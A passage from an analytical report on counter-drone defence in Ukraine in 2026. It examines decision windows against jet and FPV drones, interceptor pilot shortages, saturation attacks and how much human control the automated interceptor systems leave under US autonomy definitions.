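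Fast drones are no longer rare. Glavcom reports that attacks by jet drones rose from about 350 in June 2026 to about 2,800 in August. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that month that Russia was building around 3,000 jet drones a month, more than the propeller model. Jet drones do not always fly at full speed, because that burns too much fuel. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) says Russia often sends them against cities near the front, a few hundred kilometres from the launch point, where they can fly fast for most of the way. A crew further from the front may face the same drone flying more slowly.

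What armies ask manufacturers to build gives a good indication of how long a defender has against an FPV drone. In *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software to help gun crews recognise drones. It wanted the system to detect drones flying at around 30 m/s from about 600 metres away and engage them no closer than about 100 metres. That leaves about 17 seconds, nearly all of it for confirming the track and deciding, since a bullet crosses 100 metres in a fraction of a second. DIU also required a human in the loop, so it evidently expects a person with software support to be able to decide in that time.

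A NATO challenge to inventors on stopping fibre-optic drones described tighter conditions, with short reaction times, poor visibility and often only a few hundred metres to work in, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Mikrohullám az ukrán fronton* (2026). Much of that range is below the 440 metres a ground-launched interceptor needs in the FPV example, so a faster decision alone would not help there.

### How long people take to decide

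The second premise is that people need more time than the attack allows. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) write in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* that in many high-risk situations, such as a drone entering an airfield, operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond. The researchers, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, drew on trials of counter-drone systems from several manufacturers. They recommend timing how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, to get a camera onto the target, and to reach a verified decision that it is harmless or a threat. The argument for automation depends on these times, but the researchers publish no values for them.

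Two studies of people overseeing drones instead set a time limit on the decision. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an online experiment with 400 people, who did not need experience flying drones. They watched simulated flights in which the drone ran into trouble and requested help. They then had seven seconds, shown on a counter in the corner of the screen, to decide what it should do.

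In *Don't blame me* (2026), each participant watched ten 40-second flights. A sound signalled that the drone needed a human decision, and ten seconds later the video stopped and up to six actions appeared. The participant then had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. The researchers made every option in the last flight lead to a crash to find out how responsible people felt for a bad result.

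In both studies, seven seconds was the time limit, not a measurement of how long people need. In the second, people had up to 17 seconds from the warning sound, which is just within the 19 seconds available when an FPV drone is seen at a kilometre. But choosing from a short list of ways to save a drone is a different task from deciding whether a speck on a thermal camera is hostile. A trained crew might decide faster than a member of the public, or more slowly because the stakes are higher.

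Automated steps also take time. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) calls reports of how long detection and classification take "scarce", and cites an average of 1.16 seconds for a program that classified one drone from a single signal. In the paper's own simulation, checking the drone with a traffic system for uncrewed aircraft added about 2.5 seconds, not counting the operator's response time. Together these steps take about 3.7 seconds, during which an FPV drone at 30 m/s flies 110 metres. If they came on top of confirming the track, even a fully automatic defence would need to detect the FPV drone at about 550 metres instead of 440.

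Equipment causes some of the delay that critics attribute to people. Doroftei and her colleagues blame slow sensor updates, poor connections between systems from different makers, and controls buried in menus, as well as heavy workloads and operators' distrust of the software. They found that operators saved time when selecting a track automatically turned the camera towards it and when the screen showed the evidence in one place. Defense Daily's *DIU Solicits For Speedy, Autonomous Counter-Drone Command And Control Capability* reports DIU's complaint that current command systems cannot keep up with the decisions needed to defeat drones.

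Students at the US Naval Postgraduate School reached a similar conclusion years earlier in *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process* (Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues, 2018). They reported that the military had plenty of sensors and weapons but little to help the operator working between them. Operators struggled when too many contacts appeared at once or when they had not trained on all the equipment. The students designed software that suggests what an object is and which weapon to use, while a person still authorises the engagement. They tested its logic in a simulation but did not time any operators.

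A person is surely slower than a program at the same check, but these studies do not show whether the difference is five seconds or fifty. The number of engagements automation could save depends directly on that difference. Pettyjohn and Campbell's "matter of minutes" would make the middle band very wide, while a ten-second approval would make it narrow.

### Four ways to gain time

The third premise is that the defender cannot gain the time in any other way. The table below gives the decision window, in seconds, for three of the illustrative cases, changing one term of the formula at a time.

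| Change | Jet-powered Shahed | FPV first seen at 1,000 m | FPV first seen at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34 | 19 | −5 |
| Twice the detection distance | 125 | 52 | 5 |
| Half the keep-out distance | 58 | 25 | 1 |
| Interceptor already at the keep-out distance | 63 | 24 | 0.3 |
| Twice the interceptor's speed | 48 | 21 | −2 |

Doubling the detection distance gains the most time in all three cases. How practical each change is depends on the equipment and the terrain.

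### Earlier detection

Every extra 100 metres of detection distance gives the defender 3.3 more seconds against an FPV drone flying at 30 m/s. *Drone Detection and Tracking Using RF Identification Signals* (2023) reports on a receiver that picks up the identification signals some commercial drones broadcast. The receiver detected three models at up to 1.3, 1.5 and 3.7 kilometres. For a site with a radius of 200 metres, the paper calculates reaction times of 1.8, 1.0 and 2.9 minutes respectively. These times are the distance to the edge of the site divided by the drone's speed, which is the first term of the decision window. If the defender then spends eight seconds confirming the track and flying an interceptor out, as in the FPV cases, the shortest of these times still leaves about 54 seconds.

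Those were civilian drones sending out signals that the receiver could decode, and the fastest flew at 21 m/s. The further away a drone was, the higher it had to fly for the receiver to detect it, which is a serious weakness against drones at treetop height. The receiver would also be useless against fibre-optic drones.

Moving a sensor forward has the same effect as giving it a longer range. A sensor 500 metres in front of the position gives the defender almost 17 more seconds against the FPV drone, if its warning arrives without delay. Small Wars Journal (2026), discussing an American guide to counter-drone defence, points out that planners rarely consider terrain, radio conditions and network delays together, and that defenders lose seconds as a result. A sensor closer to the front is also more exposed to attack.

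Earlier detection of long-range drones can give a defender minutes to decide instead of seconds. If radar had tracked a 600 km/h jet drone from 100 kilometres away, a crew with the same interceptor and keep-out distance would have about nine minutes. Ukraine already passes radar tracks through its command posts to individual crews, so the ten-kilometre detection range in the worked cases may reflect a gap in coverage more than the limit of the network. But early warning is less useful when an operator can redirect the jet in flight. After one crew has spent five minutes preparing, the jet may turn towards another crew, which then has to start with much less time.

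### Nets, armour and guns

Reducing the keep-out distance gives the defender more time to decide, because the attacker can fly further before it must be stopped and the interceptor has less distance to cover. Against the FPV drone, reducing the keep-out distance by 100 metres gains 5.8 seconds, while detecting the drone 100 metres farther away gains 3.3 seconds. If the FPV drone is first seen at 300 metres, the defender has time to decide only if the keep-out distance is below 120 metres.

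A net or a layer of armour could allow a shorter keep-out distance by making a close explosion less dangerous to whatever is behind it. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* reports that the Israeli army has used nets with optical sensors as a stopgap against Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones in southern Lebanon, together with computer-aided gunsights. The article gives no figures for how many drones the nets stopped. A net protects only what is behind or under it, so a supply truck loses that protection once it leaves a covered road. When the keep-out distance is short, a missed interception leaves no room for a second attempt.

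A gun saves nearly all the time that an interceptor would spend flying. Against the FPV drone first seen at 300 metres, a gun that could reliably hit it at 100 metres would leave about three and a half seconds to decide. Hand-held weapons fall far short of this. In the tests that *The Strategic Limits of Drone Defense* describes, trained SWAT officers had limited success beyond 20 to 30 metres, a distance that an FPV drone at 30 m/s covers in a second or less, and a direct hit did not always stop the drone. DIU's requirement for improved small arms asks only for a hit at 50 to 200 metres on a small drone crossing at 7 m/s, about a quarter of the attack speed in the example.

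The guide discussed in Small Wars Journal recommends that defenders start even earlier, by making themselves uninteresting targets and making the enemy operator less confident. It treats shooting a drone down as a last resort. These measures do not give defenders more time to decide once a drone is on its way, but defenders who attract fewer attacks have to make fewer hurried decisions.

### Interceptors already in the air

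An interceptor that is already circling at the keep-out distance does not have to take off or fly out. *Minimum-Time Interceptor Selection and Obstacle-Avoiding Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs* (Rizvi and Akter, 2026) presents a mathematical model for choosing which of several aircraft should go after a target, with a launch delay for those on the ground and none for those in the air. It shows that the nearest or fastest aircraft is not always the first to arrive, because it may be facing the wrong way or have to fly round an obstacle. An airborne patrol pointing away from the attacker can therefore lose part of its head start while turning. The model is based on the assumptions that every interceptor is faster than its target and that the target flies straight at a constant speed. These may not hold for a jet or a piloted FPV drone.

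For the FPV drone first seen at 300 metres, a patrol in exactly the right place would increase the time to decide from −5 seconds to 0.3 seconds. A very fast program might manage that, but no person could. Halving the keep-out distance instead would leave about one second. Either measure would strengthen the argument for automating this engagement, because it would make the engagement winnable, but only by a machine.

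Keeping a patrol in the air is also demanding. If each interceptor could stay up for ten minutes, covering one spot around the clock would take 144 flights a day. Some Ukrainian crews avoid this by launching on the first alert and deciding while the interceptor climbs. The added flight time extends the decision window from 34 to 63 seconds for the jet and from 19 to 24 seconds for the FPV drone seen at a kilometre. However, each false alarm wastes a flight, and the crew needs a working link to call the interceptor off.

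### Faster interceptors

A faster interceptor gives the defender little extra time to decide when the two aircraft meet head-on. Even one that reached the keep-out distance instantly would add only five seconds in the FPV cases and 29 in the jet case. Head-on interceptions are also hard to steer. An interceptor at 320 km/h and a jet at 600 km/h close at about 256 metres a second, so a pilot who first sees the jet at 500 metres has about two seconds to line up.

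Approaching from behind gives the pilot longer to aim, but the interceptor has to be clearly faster than its target. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Magyar Hírlap said that an interceptor flying at 310 km/h might not catch a drone flying at 300 km/h even over hundreds of kilometres. If it started two kilometres behind, it would need 12 minutes and 62 kilometres to catch up, which is probably more than its battery allows. A soldier who flies Stings told The Kyiv Independent that his drones reach about 320 km/h at full throttle. Moskalenko thinks Ukraine needs interceptors that reach at least 450 km/h, which would let crews catch jets when they turn or slow down to save fuel. Even with faster interceptors, pilots would still have to find the target by camera, and cloud or rain can hide it.

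Ukraine has made some progress against jet-powered drones. In October 2026 Andrii Hrytseniuk, then head of Brave1, said that seven types of interceptor had already shot them down and that the government had ordered more than 1,000 of the new models. Ukraine's General Staff said the country had shot down nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4 jets over three months, and up to 80 per cent in individual attacks, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine's air defences shoot down nearly 60% of jet-powered "Geran-4" drones*. An air force spokesman quoted by Glavcom said the rate for the old Shaheds was up to 95 per cent. All these figures come from Ukrainian officials, but they suggest that the defence still works against jets, though much less effectively.

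Slower decisions cannot explain all of that fall. Machine guns cannot reach jet drones flying at five or six kilometres, most interceptors are too slow to chase them, and missiles are scarce. Crewed fighter aircraft have done much of the intercepting instead. An army that automated the decision to engage but kept its 320 km/h interceptors could still catch a 600 km/h jet only by meeting it head-on.

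## Mass attacks and the shortage of interceptor pilots

A crew with a two-minute decision window for one propeller-driven Shahed can still fail against thirty, because its only pilot is chasing the first while the others fly past. An attack with more targets at once than the defence can engage is called a saturation attack. Slow drones can saturate a defence too, so saturation is a separate pressure from speed.

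### How many interceptions one person can make

Suppose 30 drones pass a crew's position in 15 minutes, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of downing its target. A pilot who steers each interceptor for five minutes can make three attempts, for an expected 1.5 kills. If software steers and an operator only designates targets, at 30 seconds each, the operator can make 30 attempts, for an expected 15 kills. These numbers are illustrative, and the results change with the times assumed. If each flight took 15 minutes, the pilot could make only one attempt. If the operator needed two minutes to be sure of each target, the operator could make only seven.

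A person chooses every target in both cases. The tenfold gain comes from letting software steer the interceptors, and Defence24 reports that Ukrainian crews already divide the work this way against Shaheds. Letting software choose the targets too would save the remaining 30 seconds per drone, but a second operator would double the number of designations while leaving the choice to people.

Equipment also limits the number of attempts, which is the smallest of four quantities:

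attempts = min(n × T/t, S, L, c × T/f)

Here n is the number of people, t is the time each person spends on an attempt, and T is how long the attack lasts. S is the stock of interceptors, L is the number the crew can launch during the attack, c is the number that can fly at once, and f is how long each flight lasts. The expected number of kills is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success, provided each interceptor goes after a different drone.

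| Illustrative case, 30 drones in 15 minutes | Attempts | Expected kills |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot, five minutes per interceptor | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ten pilots, five minutes per interceptor | 30 | 15 |
| One operator, 30 seconds per target | 30 | 15 |
| The same operator with only 12 interceptors | 12 | 6 |
| The same operator with at most eight interceptors in the air | 24 | 12 |
| The same operator with radar that shows only 10 of the drones | 30 | about 9 |

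The limit of eight comes from *Interceptor Training and Employment* (Bower and Martire, 2026), a white paper by two American soldiers who took a Ukrainian interceptor course. They write that only about six to eight aircraft can operate in one area before radio congestion becomes a serious problem. One operator launching two interceptors a minute, each flying for five minutes, would have ten in the air at once, as many as ten pilots flying one each. Interceptors that needed no video link after launch would ease the congestion, but the operator could no longer watch them or call them off.

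Launching also takes time. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) reports that a winged interceptor takes about 15 minutes to prepare and its catapult about as long to reload, so one catapult would launch only one or two during the attack. A multicopter can take off within a minute of being placed on its pad, and crews can launch several dozen in a short time. Crews therefore use multicopters against groups of Shaheds and keep the winged type mainly for reconnaissance drones.

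In the last row of the table, the operator sends three interceptors after each of the ten drones that the radar shows, and the other 20 pass untouched. More pilots or better steering software would not help against drones that no sensor has found. Serhii "Varshava", who commands an interception company in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that low-flying Shaheds can be almost overhead without appearing on radar. Near the front, neighbouring radars also interfere with one another.

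### Why interceptors have to be cheap

If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, downing all 30 drones would take 60 interceptors on average. One operator would need half an hour to designate a target for each interceptor, twice as long as the attack lasts, so the crew would need a second operator even with automatic steering.

Sixty interceptor drones at $2,000 each cost $120,000. According to Ukrainska Pravda, that unit price is within the usual range on the Ukrainian government's online marketplace for military technology. The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful* describes a range of defences that starts with "multimillion-dollar missiles". At an illustrative $2 million each, 30 missiles would cost $60 million, even if none missed.

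Lieutenant Colonel Pavlo Verkhovod of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade, quoted by DroneXL (2026), sees little point in shooting down every drone if the interceptor costs more than its target. By that standard, $2,000 interceptors are worth using against a $35,000 Shahed even if only one in 17 hits. A defender can therefore afford to miss often, but needs enough interceptors and pilots to keep trying.

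### The size of the attacks in 2026

Russia's largest attack so far came on 13–14 May 2026, when it launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA counted 8,150 attack drones and decoys in May, the highest monthly total, and between about 4,500 and 6,450 a month from June to November. UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's October figure as 6,473 launches, about 400 more than OBOZ.UA's. In the week of 22–28 November, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, or about 273 a day, and nearly 60 per cent of them were jet-powered, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

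Russia faces the same problem. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) added up the Russian defence ministry's claims and found 15,800 Ukrainian drones shot down in November, 1,441 of them in one night.

Smaller drones are far more numerous than Shaheds. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 408,000 Russian drones shot down in just under ten months of 2026, according to UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026). Only about 35,000 were Shaheds, while nearly 248,000 were other winged drones and nearly 125,000 were multicopters, presumably including many FPV drones. The ministry did not say how many of the drones were shot down by interceptors.

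A large attack does not necessarily saturate the defence. Thomas Withington of RUSI, quoted in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), gives a rule of thumb that 10 per cent of drones get through, so launching more means that more arrive. This would happen even if the defence performed as well as it does against smaller attacks. If the defence were saturated, the share of drones getting through should rise with the size of the attack.

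OBOZ.UA's monthly figures show no such pattern. Ukraine stopped 94 per cent in May, the heaviest month, and 90 per cent in July, the lightest. The rate later fell to 86–88 per cent, probably because of the jets. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of jets and 91 per cent of everything else. But saturation happens over one town for a quarter of an hour, so it could easily disappear in a national monthly average.

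National totals also make the shortage of pilots look smaller than it is, because interceptor crews are spread across a large country and any one group of drones passes within reach of only a few of them. If all 1,567 drones of the May attack had crossed Ukraine within one hour, 131 pilots taking five minutes per interceptor could have made one attempt at each drone, and the Air Force alone had more than 300 interceptor crews by then. With automatic steering, 14 operators could have designated every drone as a target once.

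### From too few interceptors to too few crews

In 2025 Ukraine was mainly short of interceptor drones. Representatives of Group 12, a Ukrainian interceptor unit, said in Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Air Defense Units Have Filled the Shortage of Interceptor Drones* (2026) that crews often had nothing to launch during attacks that year. Charities supplied most of the interceptors until state deliveries began in October and November.

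By January 2026 Ukraine was making about 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The defence minister at the time claimed deliveries of 1,500 a day. Kamyshin, a presidential adviser, said Ukraine was already producing more than it used, and that the next problems were crews, training and radar coverage (Novyny.LIVE, *Ukraine produces more interceptor drones than it uses*, 2026).

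In February a pilot near Kostiantynivka told the Kyiv Independent (*Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense*, 2026) that his unit still did not get enough Sting interceptors, and that those it got had no software for the last stretch of the flight to the target. Frost was draining the batteries, and fog and low cloud hid the targets. Group 12 said in March that there were now enough interceptors, so supply probably improved, though unevenly.

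Jet-powered drones then created a new shortage, because most of the interceptors in stock were too slow. On 2 October Zelenskyy said Ukraine was testing five high-speed types and production of one would reach about 400 units by the end of the month, according to NV's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026). At a 50 per cent success rate, 400 interceptors would down 200 jet-powered drones, little more than a day's worth at the late-November rate. Ukrinform reported that the Air Force expected to have the numbers it needed no earlier than the end of November.

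Yurii Cherevashenko, the Air Force's deputy commander, told a parliamentary commission in October that suitable equipment was the main problem for now and finding enough pilots would be the next. According to Novyny.LIVE, he said the Air Force had filled just over 75 per cent of its pilot posts and planned to retrain some of its pilots for jet-powered interceptors.

The share of air defence that interceptor drones provide is uncertain. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that the Air Force credited them with about 30 per cent of all drones destroyed by late February. DroneXL relays a figure of 70 per cent of the Shaheds downed in January, and Just Security (2026) gives 70 per cent for the Kyiv region in February. These figures may all be right, since they cover different targets and areas.

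### What an interceptor pilot has to learn

Hitting another aircraft is harder than hitting a parked truck. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops AI-powered drones to intercept Shaheds* (2026), Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the drone maker BlueBird Tech, says that the pilot works at high speed against a target that may turn or change height, with limited battery and often only one attempt. Some Shaheds now carry a rear-facing camera and swerve when it detects an interceptor. The pilot also depends on two or three other crew members, including a navigator who tracks the target using radar data and guides the pilot towards it.

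Bower and Martire trained on the P1-SUN. The training began with a test on an obstacle course for FPV drones, with two attempts and no warm-up. Their class included 30 to 40 people who had just finished a three-week FPV course, and nearly half the class failed. Those who passed had a three-hour classroom session and then five days of training and tests. Each student flew a loop of about 10 kilometres twice a day as pilot and twice as navigator. Flights typically lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so each student spent roughly 80 to 120 minutes at the controls over the four training days. The students then took a written exam and a test flight, and some failed one or the other.

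A capable beginner can therefore qualify in about a month, which is short by the standards of military aviation. But Bower and Martire call the course basic compared with the real task of finding a threat and catching it quickly, and they want the navigator to be the more experienced member of the team. Ukraine needs much longer to give new crews that experience than to train them.

The best pilots are rare. The Kyiv Independent's *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine’s interceptor drones from blocking out Russia’s Shaheds* profiled a 21-year-old with the call sign "Ottoman", who had downed around 60 Shahed-type drones by October 2025. When asked for his secret, he said he just felt it. The army was moving him around the country to teach other crews.

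The white paper recommends that the US Army admit soldiers to interceptor training only after they meet a simulator standard and an advanced FPV standard. It also recommends that the Army certify every student as both pilot and navigator, train them with the complete ground equipment, and fail those who fall short. Under its proposals, the Army would also send selected soldiers to train with Ukrainian units and then use them as instructors.

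Software comes last in this plan. The paper argues that detection aids and terminal guidance may improve interceptors over time but "cannot substitute for baseline fundamentals". It calls automatic interception at the push of a button a noble goal that is "currently economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs excellent radars, expensive cameras and computers, and AI models, which are temperamental and sensitive to conditions.

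The two soldiers draw on one course for one type of interceptor, and they did not compare crews with and without automatic guidance. Their point about cost is convincing for a system that automates everything from detection to impact, but weaker for steering alone, since the terminal-guidance modules on Ukrainian FPV drones cost about $70. Their case for basic skills is stronger. Some Ukrainian crews still receive interceptors without guidance, and others fly by hand because the software sometimes fails, so a crew that could not fly manually would often be unable to intercept drones.

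### More crews, or better use of them

The most direct alternative to automation is to train more people. Matching the one operator who designates targets in the example would take ten pilots, or 30 to 40 people with crews of three or four. Yuriy Kasianov, a former leader of a Ukrainian long-range drone team, told the Kyiv Independent that interceptors need too many experienced operators, crews and radars ever to be an effective defence against Shaheds.

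Ukraine is nevertheless expanding its crews. Gill and Matlack (2026), in *Supporting and integrating Ukraine’s unmanned systems training into Europe’s Security Architecture*, write that it has trained tens of thousands of operators of uncrewed systems of all kinds, who can be drawn on for interceptor crews. The charity Dignitas Fund (2026) says its programme has trained more than 1,000 people on interceptors. According to Janes (2026), the Air Force also uses simulators that imitate different Geran models, which spares real interceptors and batteries.

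Colonel Pavlo Yelizarov, who took charge of short-range air defence in early 2026, thinks Ukraine already has enough people. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Given the choice of a drone or a tank* (2026), he said that 66 of the Air Force's 300-odd interceptor crews had each downed more than ten Shaheds over the year, while 170 had downed none. In one region, 24 of 28 crews had no kills.

The Air Force objected to how the press presented these figures. According to *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception* (Romanenko, 2026), its spokesman said that they covered only the first months of 2026 and that many crews were still training or waiting for equipment. He also said that interception was effectively impossible without radar. Yelizarov himself says a crew needs radar, a good interceptor and a trained pilot.

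A crew with no kills may therefore have a poor pilot, no radar data or no drones passing nearby. Automatic steering would help only if the pilot is the problem. Yelizarov's first changes were organisational. He said regional commanders used to be content if drones flew on without striking their region, so the Air Force now counts how many drones enter and leave each area. It also moves radars based on what happened in the previous attack.

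Varshava, whose brigade shot down 276 Shaheds in January, also puts crews first. Before anyone talks about automating interception, he wants enough of them to cover most approaches, which he thinks is already possible, and an all-weather interceptor, even if a person has to fly it.

### Pilots who work remotely

A pilot who can connect to interceptors at several sites is useful wherever the attack comes. In April 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, said that more than ten manufacturers had built remote control into their interceptors and that pilots could work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad (Pakhnyuk, 2026, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*). He claimed kills at distances of "hundreds and thousands of kilometres", but *Ukraine says drone operators can down targets from thousands of kilometres away*, in The Straits Times, noted that he did not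 say when or where they had happened. A Ukrainian lawmaker flew a Sting from about 2,000 kilometres away, but only in a demonstration.

Militarnyi reports that remote control should let a crew cover up to 100 kilometres of front instead of 20. If five pilots each cover 20 kilometres and the 30 drones of the example all pass through one sector, one pilot makes three attempts and the other four make none. If all five can fly interceptors from that sector, they make 15 attempts, steering every interceptor to the end, and can expect 7.5 kills, half as many as the designating operator achieves.

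The gain disappears if the enemy attacks all five sectors at once, since each pilot still makes only three attempts in 15 minutes. Each site also needs its own interceptors, someone to prepare them and a reliable connection to the pilot. Even so, remote control directly addresses the problem of having enough pilots nationally but too few in one place, and it keeps pilots away from the front.

### Sharing out the targets

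Crews that choose targets independently will sometimes chase the same drone. If 30 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of downing its target, went after 30 drones at random, they would down about 12 on average, compared with 15 if each had a different target. Software could recover those three kills by assigning targets to crews, as in Rizvi and Akter's model for choosing the aircraft that can arrive first. People would still decide which drones were hostile and mark them on a common display.

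In Ukraine, people already do much of this work. According to Ukrainska Pravda, data from dozens of radars goes to situation centres, where representatives of different units coordinate the crews and decide which weapons to use. Software could do the matching faster when there are many targets, but it depends on the same radar data. Bower and Martire write that crews with overlapping areas find it hard to tell friendly aircraft apart, so sending up more interceptors makes the situation centre's work harder.

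### Guns and crewed aircraft

Guns don't need interceptor pilots, and a gunner is free again a few seconds after a drone has passed, while an interceptor pilot is busy for minutes. Ukraine's mobile machine-gun crews shoot down only a small share of the drones, but Varshava wants them along the stretches where Shaheds fly too low for radar. Each gun covers little sky, so protecting a long route takes many crews, although they need less specialised training than interceptor pilots.

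The fighter aircraft that intercept many of the jet drones have had to use guns too. In September 2026, an Air Force spokesman told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukrainian pilots 'forced to take risks'*) that pilots short of air-to-air missiles were using their cannon, which requires precise manoeuvring against drones flying at over 400 km/h. Justin Bronk's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, published by RUSI, proposes that NATO countries form a multinational squadron of armed jet trainers to spare both missiles and front-line fighters. Both fighters and jet trainers need pilots who take years to train, while an interceptor-drone pilot can qualify in about a month.

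## Which parts of an interception are automated

An army can automate most of an interception and still leave the decision to attack with people. In a mass attack, an operator who only designates targets can send out ten times as many interceptors as a pilot who steers each one. Ministers and manufacturers tend to call an interceptor "autonomous" whether or not it chooses its own targets, so classifying one requires knowing who designates the target and who can stop its attack.

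### Three arrangements of human control

Under *approval*, the weapon attacks a target only after a person has designated or confirmed it. Military writers call this having a human in the loop. Under *supervision*, the weapon designates targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it, which is known as having a human on the loop. An *unsupervised* weapon designates and attacks targets when nobody can intervene, which is known as having the human out of the loop.

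Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing. The FPV drone first seen at a kilometre leaves the operator about 19 seconds to decide. If the operator needs 25 seconds to be sure what it is, an interceptor that requires approval does not attack in time and the drone gets through, whereas a supervised interceptor attacks while the operator is still looking. A friendly drone would survive in the first case and be destroyed in the second. The power to stop a weapon is therefore of little use unless the supervisor has time to reach a judgement, and the argument from speed rests on the claim that people don't have that time.

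If a supervised interceptor loses its radio link, nobody can supervise it for the rest of its flight. An interceptor with an approved target can't be called off after losing its link either, but it continues towards the drone that a person chose.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The standard definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The update changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the updated definition expressly includes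 operator-supervised weapons. A weapon that needs approval for each target therefore doesn't count as autonomous, but one that an operator only supervises does.

A weapon has to both select and engage targets to meet the directive's definition of autonomous. An interceptor that takes off by itself, flies to the right area, follows a drone and rams it has engaged a target without help. If a person picked out that drone beforehand, the interceptor has not selected its target, and the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* places the dividing line at the judgement of what is a target. The same distinction applies to older weapons. A soldier with an Igla missile chooses an aircraft and fires, and the missile then steers itself towards the aircraft's heat.

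The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear when an operator approves several targets at once. A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon reads this phrase, and suggests that it could in theory cover a drone whose software picks out a particular formation. An operator who approves an attack on 12 drones visible on the radar, and lets software assign interceptors to them, seems to have selected a group. But if the operator approves attacks on anything that enters a sector during the next hour, the operator has selected only a place and a time, and the software selects the drones.

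The definition classifies weapons but does not ban any of them. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop.

### What software does at each step

Software has long handled most of the *detect* and *track* steps, separating radar echoes from the background and joining successive echoes into a course. Newer interceptor systems receive this information directly. The Ukrainian company WIY Drones connects its system to SkyMap, which combines data from radars and other sensors, according to LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026). People still set the radar filters and sort out doubtful contacts.

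The *identify* step happens twice. Before launch, the crew or a command post works out what a radar track is. Once the interceptor is close, a person or software has to find the same object in the camera picture. Image recognition software compares the picture with examples from its training and marks whatever resembles a drone. SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, according to DroneXL's summary of a New York Times report. Such software can recognise the shape of a Shahed, but telling hostile drones from friendly ones is harder.

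After recognition, visual tracking follows the same object from one image to the next, even if a cloud briefly hides it. Steering software then uses the object's position in the image to adjust the interceptor's course. Any of these functions can fail while the others work, so an interceptor may follow the wrong object accurately, or recognise the right one and then lose it.

In the Ukrainian systems described below, a person takes the *decide* step. *Launch* is partly automatic in the newest ones, which take off when the operator presses a button. SkyFall is testing a system that launches as soon as radar detects an attack. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who advises the Nemesis brigade, expects walls of interceptors that launch this way without pilots, according to DroneXL, citing The Economist. Automatic launch alone would not make these interceptors autonomous weapons.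 If a person approves the target while the interceptor climbs, the arrangement still counts as approval, and some Ukrainian crews already launch before they approve the target.

In the *steer* step, an autopilot can first fly the interceptor to the area that the radar indicates. WIY Drones says its system does this with ground beacons instead of satellite navigation. For the final approach, many interceptors now use the terminal guidance that FPV crews adopted because they kept losing the link to their drones.

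In the *strike*, the interceptor collides with the target or explodes near it. WIY's pilot confirms the target and sets off the charge by hand. The company says automatic detonation has passed internal tests and that it is still refining the feature. If WIY adopts it, the operator will choose the target and monitor the rest of the interception.

### How the named systems divide the work

| System | What a person does | What software does | Combat use |
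|---|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN with AI guidance | Flies close to the target, tells the software to follow it, orders the strike | Marks the target and steers the final approach | Dozens of assisted strikes by June 2026, according to the maker |
| Brave1 "95 per cent" system | Selects the target and orders the strike | Flies to the target, recognises it, locks on and hits it | First kills in June 2026, according to Ukrainian officials |
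| LITAVR, delivered version | Flies to the target and controls speed in the final phase | Identifies the target and steers to impact | With the army since autumn 2025 |
| LITAVR, automatic version | Clicks "Start" and later "Intercept" | Takes off, catches up, locks on and waits | Field tests only as of July 2026 |
| Merops | Guides the interceptor to within sight of the target | Carries out the attack | In Ukraine since 2024 |
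| Yolka | Launches it by hand towards a target | Pursues and rams the target | With Russian forces since 2025 |

None of these systems clearly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. In each, a person picks a target, or at least launches the interceptor towards one. Nearly all the descriptions come from manufacturers, ministers or national media, so they show what the makers say the systems do.

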